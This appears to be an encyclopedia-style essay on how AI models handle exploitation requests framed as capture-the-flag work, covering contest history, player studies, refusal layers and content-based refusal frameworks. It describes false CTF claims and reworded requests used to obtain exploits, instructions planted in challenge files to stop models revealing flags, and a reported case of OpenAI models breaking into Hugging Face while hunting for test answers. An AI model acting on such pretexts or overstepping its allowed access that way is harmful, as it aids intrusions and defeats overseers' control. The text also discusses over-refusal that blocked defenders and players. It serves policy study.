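# Capture-the-flag claims in requests to AI models for exploitation help

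## What capture-the-flag competitions are and how their players use AI models

A capture-the-flag competition (CTF) is a computer security contest in which players break into programs, websites or files that the organisers have deliberately made vulnerable. Each task, or challenge, hides a short string of text called the flag, which players submit to prove that they broke in. In *The DEFCON CTF VM*, Fuzyll (2016) explains flags as tokens that represent sensitive data, such as a company's customer details. Capturing a flag is practice for taking such data, done with the permission of the machine's owner.

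A CTF differs from a crime because its players are invited to attack the target, but that invitation barely shows in the technical work. Players now use AI models in almost every stage of a challenge, and attackers have presented real intrusions as CTF work to get the same help. People who build and study these models disagree about how a model should respond to requests described as CTF work.

### Formats and categories

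Most CTFs follow the jeopardy format, named after the American quiz show. The organisers post a set of challenges, each with a description, usually some files, and sometimes the address of a live service to attack. Teams work through them in any order and earn more points for harder ones. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied a 24-hour university event with 17 challenges, each worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points.

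In an attack-and-defence contest, every team receives the same set of vulnerable services on its own server. Each team has to find the flaws, use them to steal flags from its opponents, and patch its own copies without breaking them. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), a player's account of one such final, explains that the organisers' system checks at regular intervals which stolen flags each team has handed in, then places new ones in every service. Teams also watch the traffic coming into their servers and replay the attacks they catch. The player's team scored on one challenge this way because nobody on it knew enough about audio modulation to write an attack quickly. The same final included King of the Hill rounds, which rank teams by how well their solutions perform, and LiveCTF, a series of one-on-one races with live commentary.

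Practice sites such as Hack The Box and pwn.college keep their challenges open all year. Some of their labs link several machines together, and the player has to get through one to reach the next, as an intruder would in a company's network. A person working on such a lab has no start date or team to cite.

The usual categories are the same across formats. *NYU CTF Bench*, by Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, collects 200 challenges from CSAW, a student-run event at New York University, and sorts them as follows.

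| Category | What the player does | A sample challenge | Number of the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary exploitation ("pwn") | Uses memory errors in a compiled program to gain access or read protected data | A small network program with a buffer to overflow | 39 |
| Web | Attacks a site through flaws such as injection or cross-site scripting | A web server with a riddle about smuggling dinosaurs | 19 |
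| Reverse engineering ("rev") | Works out what a program does without its source code | A program that will not print its flag | 51 |
| Cryptography | Recovers a message from weak or misused encryption | A secret code that is the sum of three others, all encrypted | 52 |
| Forensics | Reconstructs hidden data from files, memory or network traffic | A list of seemingly random numbers that conceals a QR code | 15 |
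| Miscellaneous | Anything else, often with newer technology | An Android app that appears to do nothing | 24 |

Most of the worry about AI help is over binary exploitation and web challenges, because solving them usually means attacking a running service. A challenge such as decoding a QR code from a list of numbers causes less worry because solving it doesn't help anyone break into a computer.

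### Where the contests came from and who plays

The contest began at DEF CON, the annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, probably in 1996. Fuzyll, who spent six years collecting old contest machines and files, dates the first CTF to DEF CON 4 in 1996, and CTF Wiki and SRLabs give the same year. The conference database entry InfoconDB's *DEF CON 4* places that convention on 26–28 July 1996. *NYU CTF Bench*, by Shao and colleagues, gives 1993, the year of the first convention, which looks like a confusion of the contest with the conference. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by many of the same people, gives only "mid 1990s".

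The early years are poorly documented. According to CTF Wiki, contests between 1996 and 2001 had no clear rules and no purpose-built platform. Accounts also differ on who won first. zeroday's *The first defcons* (2006) reports that the founder of the security company nCircle believed he had won the first contest, while DEF CON's founder, Jeff Moss, remembered somebody else winning the first two. According to Fuzyll, the present attack-and-defence format dates from 2002.

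Most players today are students, according to *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (Debono, 2026), a post from OtterSec, a security company that sponsors contests. Students also run many of the events. The University of British Columbia announced that its students and alumni would design the 2026 DEF CON contest with those of Carnegie Mellon University (UBC, 2026). Teams can be large and loosely joined. One Brazilian team in the 2026 DEF CON qualifier had roughly 73 people from several clubs and universities, according to CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026).

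Schools use picoCTF, a Carnegie Mellon contest for middle- and high-school students. Employers use CTFs to train staff and assess skills, as Xi and colleagues note. The US National Security Agency runs a year-round exercise for military academies. In August 2016, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a tournament with no human players. Seven computer systems competed for nearly $4 million, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

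These players vary in experience, which affects how they write their requests. In the study by Tang and colleagues, 17 of the 41 people had never played a CTF before. A model will misclassify many real players if it only recognizes those who write like professionals.

### Exploits, CVEs, zero-days and write-ups

An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw in software to make the software do something its owner did not permit. A CVE is a public identifier, made up of a year and a serial number, that lets vendors, defenders and attackers refer to the same known vulnerability in real software. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has had no time to fix, so users have no patch to install.

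For most challenges, the author writes a small program for the contest, plants a flaw in it, and knows the solution in advance, so no CVE or zero-day is involved. Some authors instead package an old release of real software that has a published CVE. An exploit for such a challenge may also work against any unpatched copy still in use.

After a contest, players publish write-ups, which explain how they solved a challenge. Debono says people learn by attempting a challenge, failing, reading somebody else's write-up, and eventually writing one for others. The SRLabs account includes a full example, with code, for a challenge built around a virtual jukebox. The program kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, and the player's team exploited that mistake to take control of the machine. The intended way to trigger the flaw came from published research on how sound waves can stop a hard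 drive from reading and writing. Write-ups like this let people find a working exploit for an old challenge by searching the web, but during a live contest no such answer should exist yet.

### What players ask of a model

Players ask AI models for anything from a short explanation to an entire solution. Tang and colleagues gave the players in their study an assistant that offered three Claude models, and collected 2,299 messages from 38 of them. A coder labelled what each player was doing. Players asked for information 402 times, handed the assistant part of a challenge 188 times, and handed it a whole challenge 210 times. The labels can overlap, so these counts are not shares of one total.

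Players also used the assistant differently than they had expected. Before the contest, 80% said they expected to work with it by trial and error. During the contest, players most often pasted in the full challenge description with a brief instruction to solve it. When the assistant proposed a command, they typically sent back the output within about 23 seconds, and they rejected less than 1% of proposed commands. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought these players were acting mainly as an interface between the model and the computer.

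Xi and colleagues classify the ways players use AI models by level of autonomy. In human-in-the-loop work, a person talks to the model, runs the tools and carries the results back. An autonomous agent plans its own steps and executes its own commands, while people only start, stop or watch it. In hybrid teams, people and agents pass work back and forth. In the main track of their 2025 competition, the 17 human-in-the-loop teams solved an average of 2.7 of the 16 challenges, compared with 5.5 for the two agent teams and 7.7 for the three hybrid teams. The comparison is weak because the last two groups had so few teams, and people who can build an agent may already have been stronger players.

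Tang and colleagues provide better evidence on agents because they studied a contest with new challenges that had no write-ups. Their best autonomous agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. Its model fees came to less than $100. At the 2025 DEF CON finals, the team that won LiveCTF ran an agent in the background. SRLabs reports that the agent solved three challenges over five matches. In one case, the human player kept working after the agent had submitted the flag.

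Models have improved since then. Debono claims that they now solve most jeopardy challenges at the first attempt. He is promoting a fund for new contest formats, which gives him a reason to put it strongly, but organisers report much the same. One organiser writes in sylvie.fyi's *ritsec 2026* (2026) that friends almost unanimously believed nobody could place well in a recent qualifier without relying on models to some degree.

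Players practising alone can use models in the same way. In oldmanlab's *My Experience using Claude Opus for Exploit Development in CTF* (2026), a player working on a practice lab told Claude Opus 4.6 that a vulnerable program was part of a CTF. The agent analysed the program, wrote a working exploit within a few minutes, and used it to gain remote control of the lab machine.

Contest rules on AI use vary widely. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans all use of language models, including autocomplete. UMassCTF (2026) created an "Old Fashioned" division because agents that solve the easier challenges can spoil the contest for beginners. The 2026 DEF CON qualifier allowed AI tools only when people directed the work. OWASP's *The Fine Print* encourages AI tools and limits play to six named practice applications. AI Village's *HalCTF* is a contest for agents, which play without human help once a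 run begins. A player who truthfully says a request is for a CTF may therefore still be cheating. Helping someone cheat harms the other contestants, but it is much less serious than helping someone break into a stranger's server, so a model may reasonably treat the two differently.

### Where a refusal can arise

An AI service can refuse help in several ways. Developers train the model itself to decline some requests, and it can take the whole conversation into account, including the user's stated purpose. The service may also run a classifier, a separate system that scans prompts or answers for dangerous content and can block them even when the main model would have helped. More slowly, the company looks for signs of abuse across a user's activity and may then restrict or close the account.

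Players often cannot tell which of these has stopped them, and researchers have not always distinguished between them either. Tang and colleagues counted 19 refusals in their logs, under one label that covered safety constraints, content moderation and value alignment. They also counted 214 logic errors and 182 fabrications. Nearly all the refusals (91%) came in conversations with people who had little experience of AI, one of whom had asked for a target's social security number. The autonomous agents did not have this problem when they used the same models on the same challenges. Tang and colleagues suspect that clumsy prompting caused the refusals, rather than a technical limit of the models. That seems plausible, but 19 cases are few, and a general chat service might treat the same players differently from an assistant built for a contest.

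The layers are also all short of information. If a user pastes a page of disassembled code into an ordinary chat and writes that it comes from a CTF, the model can read the code and may well find the flaw. But it can't tell from the code whether the program runs only on an organiser's server or also in a company's back office. A classifier works from the same text. Account reviewers have a longer record, which might show months of practice challenges or a sudden interest in one firm's network, but most of that record is also text the user typed or pasted.

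Tools help a model check a capture-the-flag claim somewhat. With web search, a model could confirm that a contest with the right name is running this weekend, but not that the file in the conversation came from it. An agent can also examine files, addresses and a live service's replies. In the practice lab that oldmanlab describes, however, the player had supplied the program, arranged the connection and told the agent what the target was. The agent had good evidence that the program was vulnerable, but almost no evidence of who owned the machine apart from the player's word.

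A CTF claim is any statement or sign in a request that the work belongs to a CTF. Such a claim may be the main difference between a student's request for help with homework and an attacker's request for help with a break-in that is under way, and anyone can easily make one. People disagree about how much weight a model should give the claim when it cannot check it.

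## The view that models should help with requests presented as CTF work

On the most permissive view, a model should believe people who say they are working on a CTF and help them with the whole task, including a working exploit, unless something in the conversation contradicts the claim. Supporters argue that people learn security by breaking things they have permission to break, and that many of them later defend real systems.

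### The educational case

The school contest picoCTF gives some idea of how many people learn this way. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) report in *Skill or Shortcut?* that the platform, which their own institute runs, has more than a million registered users and 14,000 classrooms. The 2026 contest drew 14,286 participants, 4,338 of them in middle or high school. Many users seem to care more about the challenges than the competition. After the 2019 contest, the organisers reopened its challenges, and by late 2020 about 116,000 people had registered, nearly three times the number who had competed.

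People who built careers on these contests speak of them warmly. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) is an essay by a player who entered a first contest in 2021, as a new university student, and later joined one of the top international teams. The player writes that CTFs "taught me how to learn". Members of the player's local team now look for flaws in companies' products for rewards and present at Black Hat, a large security conference. Debono writes that OtterSec's team "would not exist without them". These accounts come from people who benefited from the contests, and they don't show what share of players go into defence.

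AI help can add to what players learn. In the study by Tang and colleagues, one participant who reported no experience in any CTF category kept asking the assistant for information and used the answers to set it new tasks. This player finished second among those with no experience. Afterwards the player said that the assistant had helped with several challenges that would otherwise have been out of reach, and that the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

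Supporters of this view also argue that a model which helps with a challenge reveals no secrets, because challenges are built for strangers to attack and the solutions soon become public. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that challenge authors at the BSides San Francisco contest release source code as well as write-ups. *PicoCTF 2026*, by the contest's winner, cold (2026), explains how to solve the hardest cryptography and web challenges, with code. The web solution depends on how Chrome's PDF viewer behaves, which shows that contest work can also teach people about software in everyday use.

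This view assumes that most people who say they are working on a CTF are telling the truth. There appears to be no published count of true and false CTF claims, so the evidence is indirect. Tens of thousands of people use picoCTF every year, and the few dozen players whom Tang and colleagues studied sent over two thousand messages in a day. Presumably far fewer people are breaking into computers at any one time. However, an attacker can send many requests, and has most reason to claim a CTF when asking for something a model would otherwise refuse. False claims are therefore probably more common among requests for a finished exploit than among questions about CTFs in general. The assumption is probably right for CTF requests as a whole, but the proportion of true claims is unknown.

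### What refusals cost

Refusals sometimes affect genuine CTF players. *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (2026) is an account by one of 50 finalists, who had six hours to solve five challenges in person. During the contest, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, started refusing to use the company's Opus model for exploit work, and the error message suggested an older model instead. This did not stop the finalist from coming tenth, but the finalist later learned that some participants had access to Opus without the block because they worked in the security industry.

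In the study by Tang and colleagues, several players said refusals were the most frustrating part of using AI. Nearly all refusals happened to people with little experience of AI, so a cautious model may mostly inconvenience beginners, who don't know how to rephrase a request or what else to try.

A more serious case came in July 2026, when an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system carried out the attack and left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company's investigators tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but this meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".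 The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. They reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the days they would normally have expected.

Fortune (2026) reported that the switch to a Chinese model drew more attention than the attack. Hugging Face did not name the models that had refused. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. It also reports that the intruders were OpenAI's models, which were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) has acknowledged that its models acted inside Hugging Face's network during an evaluation.

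The investigators were responding to an incident and made no CTF claim. They wanted a model to read existing attack commands, whereas CTF players often want it to write new ones. The case shows that safeguards can stop defenders because of the material they have to handle. It doesn't show that a model should believe CTF claims, and Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise advises security teams to plan for refusals.

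That advice is harder for a small organisation to follow. In comments on the disclosure, one reader asked whether a smaller model would be good enough for companies without expensive hardware. Another replied that GLM-5.2 could run on four desktop AI computers.

### Whether refusals keep anything from attackers

Even if nearly all CTF claims are true, one serious break-in can do far more harm than one solved challenge does good. Suppose that a fraction *p* of CTF claims are false, that helping a genuine player is worth *B*, that an attack does harm *H*, and that the model's help accounts for a fraction *u* of that harm. On average, helping does more good than harm when

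(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *u* × *H*.

Suppose, for illustration, that one claim in a thousand is false and the model's help accounts for a tenth of the harm. Helping then does more good than harm on average if the harm from an attack is less than about 10,000 times the benefit to a player. If the help is worth $10 to the player, the limit is about $100,000, and some intrusions cost more than that. The case for helping therefore depends on *u* being small as well as *p*, which is why its supporters care so much whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

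Determined people can often get exploitation help even when a model refuses. Hugging Face's investigators got around the refusals by switching to an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the files needed to run it. An attacker can do the same. LakeCTF concedes that it can't enforce its ban on language models, because players could run one on their own computers.

But the substitute model may be weaker. Tang and colleagues ran the same agents with three Claude models of different strength. Their best agent scored less than a quarter as many points with Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller model, as it did with Sonnet 4.5. A refusal that moves an attacker from a strong model to a weak one may therefore take away much of the attacker's capability. The experiment used only commercial models, so it doesn't measure the gap between commercial and open-weight models, and any such gap will matter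 less as open-weight models improve.

A public write-up can fully replace a model's help only on the challenge it describes. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, gives an example of an agent searching for flags and walkthroughs while attempting Cybench, a benchmark made of old CTF challenges. A model that refuses to solve one of these challenges withholds very little from a person who can run the same search. But the search can return wrong answers. Some picoCTF players told the organisers in 2026 that their agents had submitted fake flags they had found on sites that supposedly had the answers.

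Someone who has read a write-up and faces a new target has to recognise that an old technique applies and then adapt it. Tang and colleagues note that the exact solution to one challenge rarely works in a later contest. Include Security adds that easier challenges are often small variations on earlier ones, which helps models because they have seen so many write-ups. A model can adapt the technique for a user who has read the write-up but can't apply it. The argument from public availability is therefore strong for old challenges and explanations of general techniques, but much weaker for a working exploit against a program that nobody has written about.

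Some of the help that models give only saves time. *Chain of Thought F***s everybody* (Apvrille and Cauquil, 2026), a talk by two contest organisers, gives solving times collected from players for a puzzle about a scrambled image file. People working alone took three to four hours, a model alone took 30 to 45 minutes, and a model with human guidance took 15 to 20 minutes. The model saves hours for someone who could already solve the puzzle. Speed could also matter to an intruder who expects to be noticed, but that intruder could already do the work without a model.

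Other help lets people get results they otherwise couldn't. Kearns and colleagues found that nearly half of active first-time picoCTF participants solved at least one hard challenge in 2026, compared with 20–26% in 2021, 2023 and 2024. Nearly a quarter solved three or more, compared with 6% in 2021. The platform doesn't record whether people used AI, so the link to AI is an inference from timing, but it fits what the inexperienced player in the study by Tang and colleagues said.

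At the professional level, AI help may go mainly to people who need it less. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in a 2026 contest run by the training company Hack The Box included AI agents, while most weaker teams did not.

People who want models to help everyone can't easily rely on both the educational argument and the argument that refusals change little. The educational argument is most convincing for beginners, who gain the most from a model's help when they are learning, but beginners would also gain the most from it in a real break-in. Experienced attackers gain less because they could do more of the work themselves, so the argument that refusals change little is most convincing for them.

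### Players who think the help ruins the contests

Some of the strongest opposition to this help comes from CTF players, who worry less about crime than about the effect on contests and learning.

The Include Security post compares the 2025 and 2026 contests at BSides San Francisco, both of which its author played. In 2025 only the winning team came close to solving every challenge. A year later, 16 teams solved them all, and at least 25 teams solved each one. The top ten teams had automated the whole process with software that watched for new challenges, started several agents on each one, and submitted the flags. The author came fifth playing alone in 2025 and estimates that the same skills without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026. Harder contests such as DEF CON's still had challenges that agents could not solve alone.

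The picoCTF records show a similar change. In the five years before 2026, the median time until somebody first solved a hard challenge ranged from 40 to 340 minutes. In 2026 it was five minutes. The gap between first and fiftieth place fell from 1,500 points in 2025 to zero in 2026 because all of the top 50 teams solved every challenge. A member of the first-place team, cold, writes that AI solved every challenge automatically.

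Kearns and colleagues consider other explanations for the fast solves and report that the challenges were no easier than before. Leaked answers usually lead to a late burst of solves by weaker teams, but these solves came from the top teams as soon as the contest opened. AI is the most plausible cause, although the evidence that it has harmed learning is weaker. Among people who returned for a second contest before AI tools were common, 84% improved their ranking, compared with 41% of those whose second contest came after 2023. But a player can learn a great deal without rising in the rankings if everybody else's score rises faster. The later group was also much larger and may have included more casual players. Kearns and colleagues accept that both factors explain part of the drop, but doubt that they explain all of it. They also cite a 2025 study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and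 colleagues as evidence that doing better with AI help doesn't reliably leave students able to work without it.

*The CTF scene is dead*, published in May 2026, argues that open online contests no longer work as competitions. According to the essay, beginners could once watch themselves climb the scoreboard, join better teams, and eventually face the best players. Now that teams with agents fill the top places, beginners feel pressure to use AI before they have developed their own instincts, even though "active struggle is the bit that actually teaches you". The essay suggests that beginners move to practice sites, where they have less reason to cheat themselves out of learning. It doesn't propose that AI companies refuse CTF requests.

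Debono describes how models harm the people who write challenges. A model can now produce a write-up as soon as a challenge appears, so the writer gets little feedback and has less reason to teach anything. In response, OtterSec's Save CTFs Fund offers $100,000 for new formats. The company wants contests that measure how well a solution performs as well as whether it works, and it doesn't want to ban AI. In one example, teams took apart a shooting game, worked out how it communicated, and wrote bots to beat each other at it. Debono admits that it's unclear how to do the same for binary exploitation, web or cryptography challenges. ACTION Institute's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026) reports that this student contest also adapted, adding challenges built around AI agents.

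Players at one event were less unhappy than these accounts suggest. Apvrille organises Ph0wn, a French contest with about 200 participants, and reports the results of its 2026 feedback form in *CTFs and AI* (2026). About 80% of respondents held no grudge against AI, including 30% who just wanted to win, with or without it, and 30% who took their time over a few challenges to learn. Only about 10% said AI ruined the fun when it solved a challenge easily. People who had already given up on CTFs would not have filled in the form, so the results probably understate the discontent. Apvrille thinks challenge authors mind more than players do.

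All of this weakens the simplest form of the educational argument. A student who pastes in a challenge and submits the flag has learned very little and may have spoiled the contest for somebody else. But none of this makes the student dangerous, so it is a reason for a model to change the kind of help it offers, not to refuse.

### Coaching and solving

A model can coach a player by explaining concepts, asking what the player has tried and giving hints, or it can solve the challenge itself by finding the flaw, writing the exploit and returning the flag. Some organisers have tried to push models towards coaching by planting instructions for models in the challenges.

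In December 2025, Apvrille and Cauquil hid a note to AI models in the PDF file of an easy Ph0wn challenge about messages between instruments on a boat. In it, they asked models not to spoil the exercise and supplied a fake flag for players who kept asking. The organisers described the aim as allowing help but not solutions, though the note also discouraged models from explaining how the messages worked. Several chat models complied, but one version of ChatGPT revealed the real flag. Claude told the user that such challenges exist to help people learn, and gave out the fake flag when pressed.

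The organisers doubted that the trick would keep working and dropped it before the contest in March 2026. When they tested it again afterwards, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still withheld the flag in an ordinary chat. The same model found the flag in 20 minutes inside an agent with CTF tools, and the newer Sonnet 4.6 found it in four. Apvrille estimates that planted instructions work for only a couple of months.

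Other contests have planted instructions with different aims. Insomni'hack, a Swiss event, included a file meant to disrupt agents, although Apvrille and Cauquil point out that its organisers mistyped the filename. UMassCTF considered planting misleading prompts but rejected the idea as invasive. Attackers also use hidden instructions to take control of other people's AI agents, so developers have good reason to train models to ignore them.

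Frontend Mentor, a practice site for web developers, uses a visible file in each exercise to ask AI tools to act as a tutor, with advice adjusted to the learner's level. A learner can delete the file, which seems right for a practice site. The same approach would work for security labs whose users want to learn, but it would do little in a contest with prizes, where players tend to give the AI whole challenges. In the study by Tang and colleagues, the beginners who did well asked questions, while the weakest teams often pasted in the same challenge repeatedly. That worked only 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' requests overall.

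Coaching therefore seems a sensible default for an ordinary chat with a student. It works less well when a contest allows agents, or when a player has already worked out the attack and wants help fixing a script. In those cases the person has a legitimate reason to want the finished answer, and a lesson instead would be unhelpful.

Coaching probably also lowers the risk of misuse somewhat, but this is harder to say because the organisers tested whether models revealed flags, not whether coaching would have slowed an attacker. An attacker who gets only an explanation of a class of flaw still has to find an example of it in the target and write working code, and a beginner may fail at either step. But a patient user can ask for one hint after another until the hints add up to a solution, and good coaching is supposed to make that possible. The inexperienced player who did so well in the study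 by Tang and colleagues succeeded mostly by asking questions.

Hints also differ in how much they reveal. Explaining how a common memory error works gives an attacker only what a textbook would, but pointing to the line in an uploaded program where that error occurs could be very valuable to a skilled attacker, even if the model writes no code and phrases the hint as a question. Coaching therefore lowers the risk of misuse much less when the hints are about the user's specific target than when they keep to general ideas.

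## The view that models should judge the technical content and not the CTF claim

The permissive view depends on most CTF claims being true. Other researchers want the model to ignore the claim and judge the request by its technical content: the task, the software involved, and what a finished answer would let somebody do. Such a model gives the same help to a user who mentions a contest as to one who gives no reason. These researchers argue that a claim nobody can check loses its value as evidence once attackers adopt it, even if most players tell the truth.

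### How a claim stops being evidence

The strength of a CTF claim depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a genuine player would make the claim divided by the probability that an attacker would:

LR = P(claim | genuine player) ÷ P(claim | attacker).

Once a user makes the claim, the odds that they are genuine are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 30 is strong evidence that the user is genuine, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

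Suppose nine genuine players ask for a finished exploit for each attacker who asks for one, and 60% of those players mention the contest. These numbers and the ones in the table are invented.

| Share of attackers who claim a CTF | Likelihood ratio | Odds that a user who makes the claim is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 | 270 to 1 |
| 20% | 3 | 27 to 1 |
| 60% | 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 6 to 1 |

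Only the attackers' behavior changes from row to row, and by the third row the claim provides no evidence either way. Some players just paste in the challenge without mentioning a contest, so in the last row attackers make the claim more often than players do, and it counts slightly against the user.

In the earlier comparison of benefits and harms, the amount of harm a model can risk also rises in proportion to these odds. With the same $10 benefit and one-tenth share of the harm as before, the limit is $27,000 in the first row and $900 in the third. Even in the third row, nine out of ten users are genuine, so ignoring the claim doesn't mean assuming the worst about the person who made it.

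Economists call a costless statement that binds nobody "cheap talk". *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the theory, which dates back to Crawford and Sobel's 1982 work. Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar enough things, but it can also carry no information. A student who wants to learn has little reason to mislead a tutor, so a CTF claim can still help a model choose between coaching the student and solving the challenge. The claim is much less useful when somebody wants an exploit that the model would otherwise refuse to provide.

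Attackers have already made false CTF claims, but no one has published a count, so it's unclear which row of the table is closest to the truth. The answer also depends on how much weight models give the claim. If they gave it none, attackers would gain nothing by making it, and most people who still made it would be telling the truth. The claim would then be good evidence again, until models started to rely on it and attackers had a reason to make it again.

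Technical content is harder to fake than a CTF claim. An attacker can easily change the story, but usually has to describe the target or supply its code to get an exploit that works against it.

### Five ratings for a request

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a method for writing refusal policies. Most of them work at Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers. Security experts wrote requests ranging from harmless to malicious and rated them while ignoring any stated purpose. They then looked for pairs of requests that had the same ratings but that a reasonable policy might treat differently. For each pair they found, they changed the ratings to separate the two requests, and they continued until they could find no more obvious counterexamples, which left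 five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures | Grades, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out by complying fully | None or almost none; minimal; meaningful; full or near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | The likelihood and severity of harm if the user means to attack | Negligible or none; low; medium; high; critical to catastrophic |
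| Technical complexity | The security expertise that the answer demonstrates | Non-expert; apprentice (about 1–3 years' experience); practitioner (3–10); expert (10 or more) |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the security of the user or the user's organisation | Negligible; moderate; significant; essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would make this request or a very similar one | Extremely rare or no legitimate use; quite uncommon; occasional; quite common; extremely common |

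The model's contribution to an attack depends on how much work remains for the attacker as well as the number of steps. Linder and colleagues rate a scan of private code for common flaws as a minimal contribution. The contribution is meaningful if the user also wants exploits for those flaws, and near-full if the model must then find targets online and attack them. When an action could serve several kinds of attack, the rater uses the highest reasonable contribution.

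Raters judge risk as though the user meant harm, considering how far the damage could spread, how hard it would be to undo, and whether anybody would notice in time. Complexity describes the answer, not the user's skill. Defensive benefit can be high even when the user asks for an attack, because defenders attack their own systems to test them. Expected frequency shows how many honest users a refusal would inconvenience. It is also a weak sign of intent, because attackers often make unusual requests, but so do administrators doing yearly tasks.

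The content of a request includes the system it concerns. Linder and colleagues compare two nearly identical requests to make a program run whenever a machine starts, one for Windows and one for a Cisco network device. ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, puts both in the same category. The experts rated the Windows request low risk, apprentice-level and quite common, because ordinary administrators do this all the time. They rated the Cisco request medium risk, expert-level and quite uncommon.

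### From ratings to a decision

Linder and colleagues group the ratings into two quantities that a policy has to balance. Offensive utility combines how much an answer raises an attacker's chance of success, estimated from contribution and complexity, with the harm that would follow, estimated from risk. Defensive value combines the benefit of an answer with the number of honest users who would want it. Complexity also counts toward defensive value, because an expert answer lets less skilled defenders do work they couldn't do alone.

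They assess offensive utility one answer at a time but add up defensive value across everyone who might ask. They reason that a small share of attacks causes most of the harm, while the benefits of defence are spread over many users. This makes the approach more cautious than one based on a simple count of honest and dishonest users.

Linder and colleagues give three example policies for combining the framework's ratings, written as decision trees, instead of a single formula. They don't recommend any of the three. The strictest uses two dimensions and allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. They accept that this policy would block many useful requests. The intermediate and permissive policies use all five dimensions.

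In their worked examples, changing one factor can change the decision. If a request has meaningful contribution, medium risk, apprentice-level complexity and significant defensive benefit, the intermediate policy allows it when such requests are quite common among honest users and refuses it when they are quite uncommon. For an expert-level request that is quite common and has the same contribution and risk, the intermediate policy allows it if the defensive benefit is significant and refuses it if the benefit is only moderate. The permissive policy allows all four requests, and the strictest refuses them all because the risk is above low.

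Complexity has less effect in these examples. Three of the requests differ only in whether answering them takes the skill of an apprentice, a practitioner or an expert, and each policy treats all three the same way. However, two requests elsewhere in the paper show how complexity could be the deciding factor under a different policy.

### How current models respond to wording

To show why developers need a method like this, Linder and colleagues gave three unnamed leading models two versions of one request. Both asked the model to search a company's cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, copy them elsewhere, and delete the records of this activity. Only the introduction differed. All three models refused one version and complied with the other.

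The experts rated the task as a meaningful contribution with medium risk, limited defensive benefit and few legitimate uses. The same models refused a request to scrape users' posts from websites that try to block scraping. It's hard to see why a model should refuse that but agree to take passwords and erase the evidence. These few requests show that the inconsistency exists, but not how common it is.

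Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found the same problem in the company's o3 model. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes how o3 gave full instructions for igniting a firework material from a distance, then refused a differently worded request for the same information. The researchers concluded that training a model to guess the user's intent makes it brittle, and trained GPT-5 to consider the safety of its answer instead. During training, each answer's reward was its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, so even a helpful answer earned nothing if it was seriously unsafe.

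Yuan and colleagues also compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects, including cybersecurity. The model trained on the safety of its answers did better on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and was about as safe as the other on plainly malicious ones. This is the best evidence that judging content can work in practice, although OpenAI was assessing its own method and the prompts covered much more than hacking.

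Linder and colleagues didn't run a comparable test. They showed that experts could use the five dimensions to describe requests, but not that a model using those dimensions would stop more attacks or refuse fewer honest users. They call the framework a synthesis of expert judgment and don't claim that it measures anything objectively.

Irregular also has a commercial interest in the subject. In a press release about raising $80 million, Irregular (2025) reported millions of dollars in annual revenue and named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies it works with. It tests models' hacking ability and recommends safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*. A refusal policy that needs expert ratings and regular audits would create more work of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, paid for part of the research, but this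 reduces the concern only a little. Irregular has real expertise but is not infallible. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that models from four developers broke into outside systems during Irregular's tests.

### Three requests with the same CTF claim

Suppose three users each say they are working on a CTF. The first asks how a memory protection works in a small practice program, such as a check that stops the program when something has overwritten part of its memory. The second pastes in a short challenge and asks the model to solve it. The third asks for a working exploit for a named, recently published CVE in software that many companies run.

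The ratings below are illustrative and don't come from Linder and colleagues. Other raters could reasonably choose differently.

| Dimension | Explain a memory protection | Solve a short supplied challenge | Write an exploit for a recent CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Minimal | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Negligible | Low | High |
| Technical complexity | Apprentice | Practitioner | Expert |
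| Defensive benefit | Moderate | Negligible to moderate | Negligible to moderate |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | Quite common | Quite common | Quite uncommon |
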